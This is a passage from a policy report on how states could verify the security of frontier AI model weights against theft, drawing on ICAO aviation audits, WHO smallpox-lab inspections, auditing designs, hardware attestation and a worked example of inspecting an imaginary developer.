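Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states may find it easier to agree on protocols that specify outcomes rather than actions. a requirement such as "An OC3 operation should fail" reveals no secrets and stays valid when software changes. However, it is hard to check, because someone has to attempt the attack, and one failed attempt does not prove that the next will fail. A list of measures is easier to inspect, but attackers can study it. A sensible compromise would be to list measures for SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts agreed on what works, and to add outcome tests from SL3 upwards.

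### Existing commitments and standards

Governments and companies have made several promises about AI security, but most are too vague to test. A requirement is testable if two competent reviewers with the same evidence should agree on whether a company meets it.

The G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has since run a voluntary reporting scheme in which developers describe how they apply the code. In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026.

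Formal standards bodies have also published security standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is a long-established international standard for managing information security. The European standards body ETSI turned Britain's voluntary code on AI cybersecurity into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223.

| Agreement or standard | What it asks for on weights | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
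| Hiroshima code | An appropriately secure environment with limited access | No, because it sets no level of security |
| OECD reporting | A description of the developer's security practices | Only whether the developer has answered |
| Seoul commitments | Investment in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for unreleased weights | Barely, since almost any spending would count |
| Paris Call | Nothing specific on theft | No |
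| ISO/IEC 27001 | Nothing specific; the company chooses controls after assessing its own risks | Yes, for the management process |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Proportionate protection for confidential weights | Partly: an inventory of assets is testable, "proportionate" is not |

ISO/IEC 27001 auditors check that a company has assessed its risks, chosen controls and followed its procedures, and a company can fail the audit. But a company that expects criminals and one that expects a foreign intelligence service can both pass with very different defences. An international body could make the standard more useful for protecting weights by specifying the class of attacker that companies must defend against.

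European standards bodies are also preparing *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a set of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems in general. It was still a draft in May 2026.

The Seoul commitments were more useful indirectly, because the companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, and some of these refer to RAND's security levels. A reviewer could in principle check whether a company meets the level it chose. But the frameworks do not set a common standard, because each company can still choose a lower level or revise its framework.

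The Paris Call shows that governments can agree on AI standards without addressing the theft of model weights. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments, both of which mention weights, with preparing the way for cooperation. The full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promises common technical standards for evaluating models and managing their risks. It also covers the removal of a model's safeguards, which a thief could attempt after stealing the weights, but it does not cover how developers should prevent the theft.

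The declaration's signatories see value in sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, which could include stolen weights, but they do not say which incidents a company must report or how quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration, saying it lacks the power to make signatories comply.

Its membership is also limited. Stanciuc initially listed six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government's text lists nine countries, including Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

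The declaration commits its signatories to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments could use this wording to cover weight security without a new treaty. For example, they could agree that developers must keep the weights of their most capable unreleased models at SL3 and that an outside team must test this every year. Each government would then have to recognise the rule at home, and companies in countries that had not signed would not be bound by it.

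## Compulsory international security inspections in aviation and smallpox research

A common standard achieves little unless someone checks that companies meet it. Governments refused to let an international body check security at nuclear sites, but they have accepted international security inspections in at least two other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how governments protect airports and aircraft. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects the two laboratories allowed to keep the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia.

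These inspections are compulsory only in a limited sense, because neither body can force its way in. But member states agreed in advance to repeated visits, so a government can avoid one only by openly refusing or delaying it, whereas it can avoid a voluntary IAEA mission by doing nothing.

### How ICAO audits a country

ICAO's security rules are in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Among other things, they require governments to ensure that passengers and baggage are screened, unauthorised people are kept out of restricted parts of airports, and cargo is protected.

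ICAO began auditing states against these rules in 2002, the year after the September 2001 attacks. ICAO's *The Universal Security Audit Programme* (2026) describes how the audits have changed since then. The first round ran until 2007, and ICAO kept the results confidential. The second, from 2008 to 2013, added security rules from Annex 9, which deals with border formalities, and gave other states limited information about the results. According to ICAO's *USAP CMA Activities*, ICAO concluded from this round that a uniform audit did not suit every country. In 2015 it moved to what it calls continuous monitoring, and it now audits states against 93 of the 95 standards in Annex 17 and 23 standards in Annex 9.

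Under continuous monitoring, ICAO collects information about each state between visits and uses it to decide when to return. It scores the threat in the country, the weaknesses in its security, and the amount of air traffic. ICAO's training examples, which use invented countries, multiply the three scores to get a priority score. "Adoradéa" scores 4 for threat, 11 for weaknesses and 7 for traffic, which gives 308 and an audit every three years. "Olasko" scores 2, 2 and 10, which gives 40 and an audit every ten years. AI inspectors could use a similar formula to visit badly protected holders of valuable models most often, but ten years between visits would be far too long in an industry that replaces its models within months.

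ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Conduct* (2026) describes how an on-site audit works. The auditors first read the country's regulations and inspection records and interview officials. They then go to an airport and watch staff screen passengers, search aircraft, check passes and handle cargo, at night if necessary. ICAO may add a second airport based on its own risk assessment. Thailand's audit in November 2025 lasted two weeks and covered airports at Bangkok and Chiang Mai, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025).

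The auditors work through a list of questions, each tied to one standard, and issue a finding and a recommendation for every unsatisfactory answer. They normally record a finding if a state cannot produce evidence that it does what a question asks about. They accept methods that the questions do not mention if those methods achieve the same result.

The audit is a limited test of security. ICAO notifies the state in advance, works only with the state's approval and expects an official to accompany the team. The auditors are not allowed to run covert tests, such as trying to carry a dummy weapon through a checkpoint. Staff who know foreign auditors are watching will probably be more careful than usual.

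ICAO audits the government's supervision of aviation security, not individual airports or airlines. Its auditors visit airports to help them judge whether the national authority finds faults and gets them fixed. This lets a small international staff cover nearly every country. The approach would save less work in AI, because auditors in a country with only two or three frontier developers would have so few sites to sample that auditing the regulator would come close to inspecting the companies.

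### Scores and significant security concerns

ICAO gives each state two main scores. One, effective implementation, averages the state's performance on eight elements of oversight, from having the right laws to resolving problems that inspectors find. The other measures the state's compliance with the Annex 17 standards.

An average audit score can hide a serious weakness. A sample report in ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026) gives an invented state 77.8 per cent overall, with 100 per cent for legislation but only 58 per cent for quality control, the inspections and tests by which a government checks its own airports. The scores also do not measure how likely an attacker is to get through.

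ICAO sends the state a confidential report within 60 days of the closing meeting, and the state has another 60 days to submit a plan to correct the problems. Other governments see two charts on a secure website, one for each score. The public sees neither chart, although a state can announce a good result itself. Oman's Civil Aviation Authority did so in *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025), after an audit that February.

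ICAO moves faster when it finds a "significant security concern", which means that a state is letting flights continue although a critical control is failing and the risk is immediate. If auditors discover, for example, that a state loads unscreened baggage onto international flights, they warn its officials during the audit, and an ICAO committee has 15 days after the closing meeting to confirm the concern. The state then has 15 days to act. If it does not, ICAO tells all member states that the state has an unresolved concern but withholds the details, as ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains. After three months, ICAO also names the area of security involved. If the state reports that it has solved the problem, ICAO sends a team to check. It had made 23 such visits by the end of 2025.

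A state that refuses audits, keeps postponing them or does not carry out its corrective plan goes before a review board chaired by ICAO's Secretary General. The board can refer the state to the 36-state ICAO Council. ICAO cannot ground aircraft. Most of the pressure comes from other governments, which can demand extra checks on flights from the country or refuse to let them land.

This method could backfire with model weights. ICAO can warn its members about weak baggage screening because hardly any of them would want to exploit it. A warning about a flaw in an AI developer's defences would reach the intelligence services most likely to exploit that flaw, and with so few frontier developers, they would know where to look even from a notice without details. An AI agency would need to limit such warnings to the developer and its government until the flaw was fixed, and so would lose much of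 the pressure that ICAO gets from other states.

### What the aviation audits have achieved

Compulsory audits have given ICAO much wider access than the IAEA gets by invitation. From 2015 through 2025, ICAO carried out 291 audits and related visits or reviews, covering 181 states. The total includes 205 on-site audits, or about 19 a year, compared with fewer than four of the IAEA's IPPAS missions a year. ICAO did this even though it had to postpone many visits during the pandemic.

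In September 2025, after more than two decades of audits, only 46 per cent of states had reached 75 per cent effective implementation, according to ICAO's *Global Aviation Security Plan*. ICAO aims to get member states to that level by 2033, a target that Passenger Terminal Today describes as ambitious. Some of the states below 75 per cent probably lack money and trained inspectors, which audits do not supply. Oversight might be worse without the audits, but the 46 per cent figure is a reason not to assume that AI companies or their regulators would meet a standard merely because someone was checking.

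ICAO has also had trouble protecting its own data. It confirmed that a security incident involved about 42,000 job application records, which a hacker called Natohub claimed to have released. Those records were not audit reports, but an agency that stored descriptions of AI companies' security weaknesses would attract much stronger attackers.

### WHO inspections of the smallpox laboratories

Smallpox is the only human disease that vaccination has eradicated. Two laboratories keep live samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a state research centre at Koltsovo in Siberia.

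The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, told WHO in 2007 to inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* quotes the resolution, WHA60.1, which requires storage and research to meet "the highest requirements of biosafety and biosecurity". Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or escape, and biosecurity means preventing theft or misuse. The Assembly also asked WHO to publish its inspection reports after removing sensitive details. The duty to admit inspectors is more political than legal, because an Assembly resolution is not a treaty.

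WHO sends independent experts from several countries and fields. According to Domestic Preparedness, the same team inspects both laboratories, which would help it apply the same standards to each.

WHO (2018) describes its five-day inspection of the CDC in May 2017. The team spent one day in the high-containment laboratory, its supporting systems, the long-term virus store and the isolation hospital. Only two inspectors could enter the store. The United States let two representatives of VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory, observe the inspection of one of its most sensitive sites, though they had to leave for the team's private discussions and the presentation of its findings.

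The team examined 16 subjects, including risk assessment, the virus inventory, staff training, protective clothing, emergency plans, transport and security. It graded each problem by urgency, from priority 1 (improvement is advisable) to priority 3 (immediate action is required). It found no priority 3 problems. A typical priority 2 finding was that trainers did not consistently sign staff training records. The team also asked for documents on how the isolation hospital had tested its fumigation procedure but did not receive them.

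WHO schedules inspections during annual maintenance, when staff have decontaminated the laboratory and inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. Inspectors therefore don't see anyone working with live virus. In 2017 they partly made up for this by choosing archived camera footage of a transfer of material and comparing it with the written procedure. Reviewers of an AI company could likewise pick past operations on the weights at random and check them against access logs and video.

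The public can learn much less about security than about safety. The 2017 report covers security in two short paragraphs, which mention several layers of access control and protection for the archived virus and conclude that the team "did not have any concerns". WHO cannot safely publish the details, but without them readers cannot judge how thoroughly the team looked. Five days would not be enough to find every weakness a well-prepared thief could use, and WHO wrote that the report placed no responsibility on WHO itself.

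Publication can also be slow. The report on the May 2022 CDC inspection has a 2024 reference number (WHO, 2024). A two-year-old account of an AI developer's defences could describe systems the company had already replaced.

### Inspections during the war in Ukraine

WHO has continued to inspect VECTOR since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits in October 2023 and November 2025. The last inspection before these ended in February 2019, so the laboratory went more than four and a half years without one. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, since the CDC also had no inspection between May 2019 and May 2022. The war may also have lengthened the gap at VECTOR.

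Inspections on the American side have also continued despite political strain. By October 2025 the Trump administration was again withdrawing the United States from WHO, and Russia had said it would explore leaving (Pandora Report, 2025). Inspectors still visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO's (2026) summary of the CDC visit reported no issues needing immediate correction and asked for a plan to address lesser ones.

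Problems arose at both sites during the long gaps between inspections. In September 2019, seven months after inspectors left VECTOR, a gas cylinder exploded on the fifth floor of a laboratory building and caused a fire, according to Proto Thema's *Gas explosion rips through Russian laboratory containing smallpox, Ebola & HIV viruses!* (2019). In 2021, a freezer at the CDC was out of service for four months, according to the forum post *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection*, which quotes a WHO committee report. Neither case shows that an earlier inspection would have prevented the fault, but visits every two years cannot replace constant supervision by the laboratory and its government.

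WHO also inspects only the places that are supposed to have the virus. In 2014 staff found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a Maryland laboratory, and Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, points out that other unknown stocks may exist. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the CDC promised to invite WHO to watch it destroy the samples if they proved viable. Unknown copies are a greater danger with model weights, because nothing goes missing from the inventory when weights are copied. An agency that inspected only declared sites could pass them all while another copy sat on an unprotected server.

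The right to inspect has not spread to other dangerous laboratories. Russia has accepted regular inspections at one laboratory, but not similar openness at an anti-plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, where a worker died in October 2026. Russia's health watchdog said there was no risk of an epidemic, while WHO and the United States pressed Moscow for more transparency, according to *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency on plague* (Chernova, Ullah and colleagues, 2026). Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) treats the case as evidence of gaps in international law.

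### Why states consented

Five conditions could explain why governments accepted inspection in these fields. Nuclear physical protection is a useful comparison because governments refused it there.

| Condition | Aviation | Smallpox | Nuclear physical protection | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | No | Yes, two | No, hundreds | Few developers, more data centres |
| Shared enemy | Yes, mainly terrorists | Yes, including the virus itself | Yes, thieves and terrorists | Only in part, because some members are likely thieves |
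| Commercial access at stake | Yes | No | Sometimes, through supply agreements | Possibly |
| Little military value | Yes | No, but both hosts have the virus | No | No |
| Existing duty to other states | Yes | Yes | Only for international transport in 2001 | No specific duty |

Three fields are too few to isolate the effect of any one condition, but they show that states can accept inspection even when there are many sites, since they accepted it both at two laboratories and across a worldwide network of airports. The number of sites mainly affects how closely inspectors can look. WHO can spend a week at each laboratory, while ICAO has to sample airports and rely on national supervisors. Inspections like WHO's would suit the few companies that train frontier models. ICAO's approach might work better for foreign data centres that hold copies of the models, if these become numerous.

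A shared enemy seems to help governments accept compulsory inspections, but it is not enough, since governments also fear nuclear terrorists and still refused compulsory reviews of nuclear security. For model weights, governments might most readily accept inspections that cover only defences against criminals and terrorists.

Commercial access probably matters a great deal in aviation. A country with poor security risks losing flights and visitors, while a trusted one can save its passengers time. International Airport Review describes agreements under which states recognise each other's departure security checks so that they do not have to repeat them. The smallpox laboratories have no comparable commercial reward, so such a reward cannot be a necessary condition either.

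Proposals for jurisdictional certification borrow from aviation because AI companies want access to foreign markets, which gives other governments some leverage. The parallel is imperfect. A government that turns away a flight from a badly protected airport keeps a possible bomb out of its territory, but if it blocks an AI service whose weights are badly protected, a thief can still steal the weights and use them against that country. The block would protect its citizens only if the lost sales persuaded the developer to improve its security.

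The smallpox case shows that states may admit inspectors to a site with military significance. The virus could be used as a weapon, and VECTOR was a centre of Soviet biological warfare research. But Russia and the United States both have the virus, so an observer from one laboratory has little to gain by stealing it from the other. Each government also gets regular outside reports on its rival's laboratory in return for opening its own.

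The American and Chinese governments could make a similar exchange over AI, but the stakes would be less equal. An inspector who helped steal a leading American model could give China capabilities it did not yet have. Governments also intend to use AI for military purposes, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons. The military value of frontier weights is therefore a more serious obstacle to inspections than the military potential of smallpox, unless inspectors can check the defences without coming near the weights.

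The last condition is an existing duty to other states. Annex 17 dates from 1974, so governments had been obliged to protect aviation for 28 years before ICAO began to audit them. The countries that together eradicated smallpox agreed that only two laboratories should keep the virus, and the Assembly has repeatedly debated whether even those should destroy it. Inspection is in effect one of the conditions for keeping it. By contrast, when nuclear experts rejected oversight in 2001, no treaty yet required states to protect material in domestic use. That duty now exists but has not led to compulsory inspection, so a duty alone does not guarantee inspections.

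No treaty requires states to protect model weights, so an inspector would have no agreed obligation to hold them to. In aviation, governments accepted the duty first and inspections followed 28 years later. They might take the same approach to model weights, but inspections that came so late would be of little use.

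## Reviewing a developer's security without exposing it

A team that properly examines an AI company's security will produce a list of weaknesses. One entry might describe a backup server that still accepts a former contractor's password and whose logs nobody reads at weekends. The developer needs that entry to fix the fault, but a thief could use it to get in. If the team leaves such details out, it can share its report safely, but other governments have little reason to believe the conclusion.

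Arms inspectors have an easier task than reviewers of an AI developer's security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how the START I treaty let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's nuclear sites at short notice and watch certain facilities around the clock. They were mainly counting weapons, which reveals far less than examining a site's security would.

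### Reasons for secrecy

Developers and their governments have several reasons for keeping reviewers out, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What the host does not want to reveal | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | A server that accepts an old password | Repairing the flaw before any report leaves the site |
| Intelligence sources | Knowledge that a foreign service is targeting one supplier | Leaving the detailed threat assessment with the host government |
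| Classified methods | A secret technique for testing defences | Having the host's own cleared experts run the test |
| Trade secrets | A network layout that hints at how the developer trains its models | Confidentiality agreements and limits on who reads what |
| Embarrassment | A claim of SL4 that turns out to be false | A fixed date for publishing a result |

Avoiding embarrassment is not a good reason for a host to withhold information, but the host can easily claim one of the other reasons instead because outsiders cannot see what it is withholding.

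Commercial secrecy alone can stop an agreement. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see. A Brazilian inspector might need an American licence to read a document that an American colleague could read freely.

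Governments are cautious even with close allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. A government that wants Britain to wait for a model is unlikely to give an international agency a list of flaws in the developer's defences, although this request concerned models rather than security flaws, and its stated aim was to secure American systems first.

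A shortage of qualified people adds to the difficulty. Many commercial consultants can check whether a company meets SL2, but to judge a claim of SL4, a reviewer has to know how leading state intelligence services work, including what they can do to a chip on its way to the customer. Few people outside the services know this, and secrecy laws usually still apply to those who leave. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding audits to need government involvement and possibly security clearances. An international agency could hire retired intelligence officers, but its members would question those officers' loyalties.

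### Peer teams by invitation

The simplest design copies the IAEA's advisory missions. The developer's government would approve the experts, the sites and the evidence the experts see. Only that government would receive the report, so other governments would learn little more than that the visit took place.

The host's veto limits the team's expertise as well as its independence. Washington would probably refuse Chinese experts, and Beijing would refuse Americans. Both might accept a team from Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore, but few of its members would know from experience how a leading state intelligence service attacks.

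The choice of sites matters just as much. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which auditors reach a correct conclusion about one part of a company and wrongly extend it to the whole. For example, a developer may protect its public service well but leave its weight storage exposed, or it may have sent a custom model's weights to a data centre that a customer controls. The developer can cause such an error accidentally or deliberately.

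The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome independent evaluators inside their companies. In response, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions for the companies to meet first. A security mission would probably start with the same argument over terms. The mission could still help a developer that wants advice, but a suspicious government would learn almost nothing from it.

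### National audits with an international check

In another design, national auditors do the detailed work, since they can hold clearances and see everything, including the flaws. They report in full to the developer and its government. An accredited international body then checks the auditors' training, methods and independence, and reads a sample of their working papers with the sensitive details removed. Other countries receive its judgement of the auditors, much as ICAO judges governments more than individual airports.

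Brundage and colleagues propose something similar within a single country. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies, would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would accredit auditors by tier and speciality, so a firm might qualify to test networks but not to examine chips. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an auditing firm and a company it audits. Someone other than the audited company would pay for the more demanding audits, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

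They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit of a developer's defences. RAND's security levels rate the defences themselves.

| Assurance level | Length of audit | What auditors could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Sloppy practice and basic security failures in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
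| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by an organisation with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for an agreement between the United States and China. It would involve unannounced inspections, several audit teams chosen independently of one another, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered it not yet feasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the cost is small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model.

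National auditors may answer to a government that wants a good result. An international reviewer who sees only redacted audit papers can tell whether the auditors asked the right questions, but not whether the answers were true. As a partial remedy, the international body could test the auditors by building a small data centre with worthless weights, planting security flaws in it and counting how many each national team finds. This would reveal nothing about a real company's defences, but a team could do well in the test and still go easy on companies at home.

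Outside auditing of the leading companies is only beginning. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. They concern safety, so it is unclear how closely the auditors will look at theft. If each company chooses its own auditor and method, an international body will find the results hard to compare.

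### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact while the host shields everything else. Some of the best-known rules for it are in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member can request a challenge inspection of another member, which cannot refuse it. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors can start within 12 hours of giving notice. In return, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have the inspectors pick a few buildings at random to inspect.

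Much of the evidence inspectors need is on an AI company's computers, so the company cannot simply log them off during an inspection. It can, however, control how inspectors see the evidence. Inspectors could read documents in a room without phones, use the company's machines and leave their notes behind. Brundage and colleagues point to practices that companies already use in mergers, such as a "clean team" that reads the other company's confidential files but stays out of business decisions that the knowledge could influence. Auditors can also divide the work, with one person studying the network and another the staff checks, so that no single auditor sees everything.

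The inspectors take away an agreed conclusion and whatever they can remember. A trained spy could remember a supplier's name or the position of an unguarded door, which might be enough to help a thief. Dividing the work among inspectors reduces this risk but makes some flaws harder to find. Suppose one inspector learns that a maintenance contractor can connect to the storage network, and another learns that the company does not vet its maintenance contractors. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they mean that a thief could reach the network by working as a contractor.

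Hosts could also use managed access to hide bad results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, assume the worst when a company refuses access without adequate justification. This rule works less well for security reviews, because the host often has a good reason to refuse.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that rival governments might jointly build an AI system that examines sensitive material and releases only a harmless final answer. Such a system could do part of a weight security review by reading every access rule inside the building and reporting only whether one person could copy the weights alone. But both governments would have to trust it, and a system that is good at finding flaws would also be a useful hacking tool. The host would need to keep it isolated and erase its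 memory afterwards.

### A published pass or fail

An agency could also publish only the result of its review, such as "meets SL3", and keep the findings secret. Its inspectors might still see as much as they would under managed access.

Even publishing only the result of a review can help an attacker. A published fail would point to a weak developer, just as an ICAO-style warning would. Publishing only the passes would not solve the problem, because if four of five frontier developers appeared on the list, readers could guess that the fifth had failed. A pass at SL3 also suggests that a leading state intelligence service could still get in.

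To reduce the danger, the agency could give a failing developer several months to fix its security, publish all results on the same day each year, and use the same wording for companies that have failed, postponed a visit or not yet had one. This would protect the developer, but other governments might not learn of a serious weakness for most of a year.

A pass also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, which for model weights might mean a new data centre or a different supplier of encryption hardware. Announcing that a pass had lapsed would reveal to attackers that the company had changed its defences, and new systems often have undiscovered faults.

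### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation, which the SL5 Standard requires of AI chips, lets a reviewer check a machine's software remotely. The chip uses its built-in private key to sign a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, along with a random number the reviewer has just sent. If someone has changed even one line of code, the hash will not match that of the approved software. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

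The developer shares the fingerprint and signature while keeping the software and weights on site. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers could use the same approach to prove facts about the work their chips do without revealing a model's design, training data or weights. The chips would do the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that not even the machine's owner can read. Nvidia's H100 provides such an area on the AI chip itself. The study concludes that using these environments to check compliance with AI rules still requires research and development. Brundage and colleagues describe an early trial on H100 chips with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

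In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers who send their weights to a customer's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The machine first asks a "key broker" for a single-use challenge, and its processors sign a reply that ties the challenge to the software it is running. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent, and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. Only if everything matches does the broker send the decryption key, in a form that only the approved software on that machine can open.

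OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration only runs the broker and the customer's machine inside one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. A set of 91 public tests checks the logic of the standard but skips the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. A developer therefore has to run a separate test on the machines it plans to use to find out whether real hardware follows the standard.

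The standard also cannot detect a stolen key. An attacker who extracts a chip's private key can put a valid signature on a false fingerprint. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this kind, and OPAQUE acknowledges their work. A government has plenty of opportunity to attempt one in a data centre on its own territory. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states.

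Attestation covers only what the chip measures. It will not reveal a bribed guard, a flaw in the approved software or an earlier theft of the weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers adding special security hardware to AI chips, acknowledges that this hardware would provide no evidence about data centres that lack it.

An international body might get more use from the key broker's records. Each entry would show that an approved machine had received a key, so the records would reveal how many authorised copies could run and where. They would also help thieves locate those copies, so it would be safer to give the body only the totals for each country.

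### Joint monitoring of data centres

Rival governments could also monitor data centres together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, surveyed the options and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
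- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think states could eventually combine these into convincing evidence that a country is keeping an agreement on large-scale AI. But until researchers make much more progress, a determined state could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

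Physical inspection is also possible now. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count AI chips, check a random sample against a register and install cameras to show that none leave the building. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. One equivalent is a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, similar to the lists of nuclear material that operators prepare for the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility low because no central body exists that could demand it.

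Most of this monitoring would show how a country uses its chips, not whether its weights are safe. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A thief can run a stolen model on far fewer chips, and copying the weights to a hard drive would hardly change a building's power use.

Monitoring could better protect a model's weights if governments agreed to keep them in a few registered data centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to find every running copy of a model. The monitors would need assurance that even the host country's officials could not smuggle out a copy, a stricter requirement than most security rules impose. Joint teams could search people leaving the building and measure how fast data leave the network without reading the data.

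Monitoring equipment could itself put the weights at risk, because a foreign device attached to the machines that hold them could be used for spying. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory with agreed sensors, raised a similar fear. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Governments could similarly agree on a joint design for monitoring devices that either side may build and both may take apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the problem by looking for a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust.

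### A two-week visit to an imaginary developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield keeps the weights of its best unreleased model in one data centre and claims to meet SL4. An international agency sends eight inspectors for two weeks under managed access. Larkfield's government has approved each of them, but the inspectors choose their samples on the day.

| Question | Evidence shown | Evidence withheld |
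|---|---|---|
| Where are the copies of the weights? | The inventory, a year of transfer records and a check of servers the team picks | The weights and the model's design |
| Can one employee copy them alone? | A failed attempt to do so, and 20 past approvals drawn at random | The employees' names |
| How fast can data leave? | A timed transfer of a dummy file | The full network plan |
| Are the four layers of security independent? | A test system without real weights, on which engineers switch off one layer at a time | Product names, settings and classified devices |
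| Do the machines run approved software? | Fresh attestations from chips the team picks | The source code |
| Has the company vetted everyone with access? | Coded records giving the type and date of each check | Identities and intelligence files |
| Has anyone tested the site with a state service's methods? | A signed government statement giving the length of the test and confirming that Larkfield fixed the serious faults | The methods and findings |

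The team spends the first three days reading documents and the next four running tests. On the sixth day it finds that a former contractor's account still works. The team tells Larkfield in person, which closes the account that evening, and the team tries it again the next morning. The written record of the fault stays in the building. The team interviews staff on the eighth and ninth days, away from their managers, and agrees its conclusions on the tenth.

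A small random sample can easily miss lapses. If 5 per cent of past copying operations lacked a proper second approval, the chance that 20 randomly chosen records would all look correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 60 records it would fall to about 5 per cent. A larger sample takes the inspectors only a few more hours and reveals little more about Larkfield's defences, so the agency should insist on one.

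The question about state-level testing is the most important for an SL4 claim, and it is also the one on which the team sees least. The inspectors have only a statement from Larkfield's government, which may want the company to pass. They could honestly publish this sentence:

> At the one site Larkfield declared, the controls we sampled worked or were repaired during our visit, but we could not confirm that the site meets SL4.

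Larkfield would prefer the wording "Larkfield meets SL4", and its government might press for it. If the agency agreed, it would be vouching for a test whose results it had never seen.

### What the sentence is worth to other states

How much the sentence reassures another government depends on how often the agency would publish it about a developer with poor security. Suppose the government initially sees a 30 per cent chance that Larkfield meets SL4. Suppose also that the team would reach the same favourable finding at 90 per cent of developers that meet SL4 and at 50 per cent of those that do not, since two weeks is too short to find subtle flaws. After reading the sentence, the government should put the chance at

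(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

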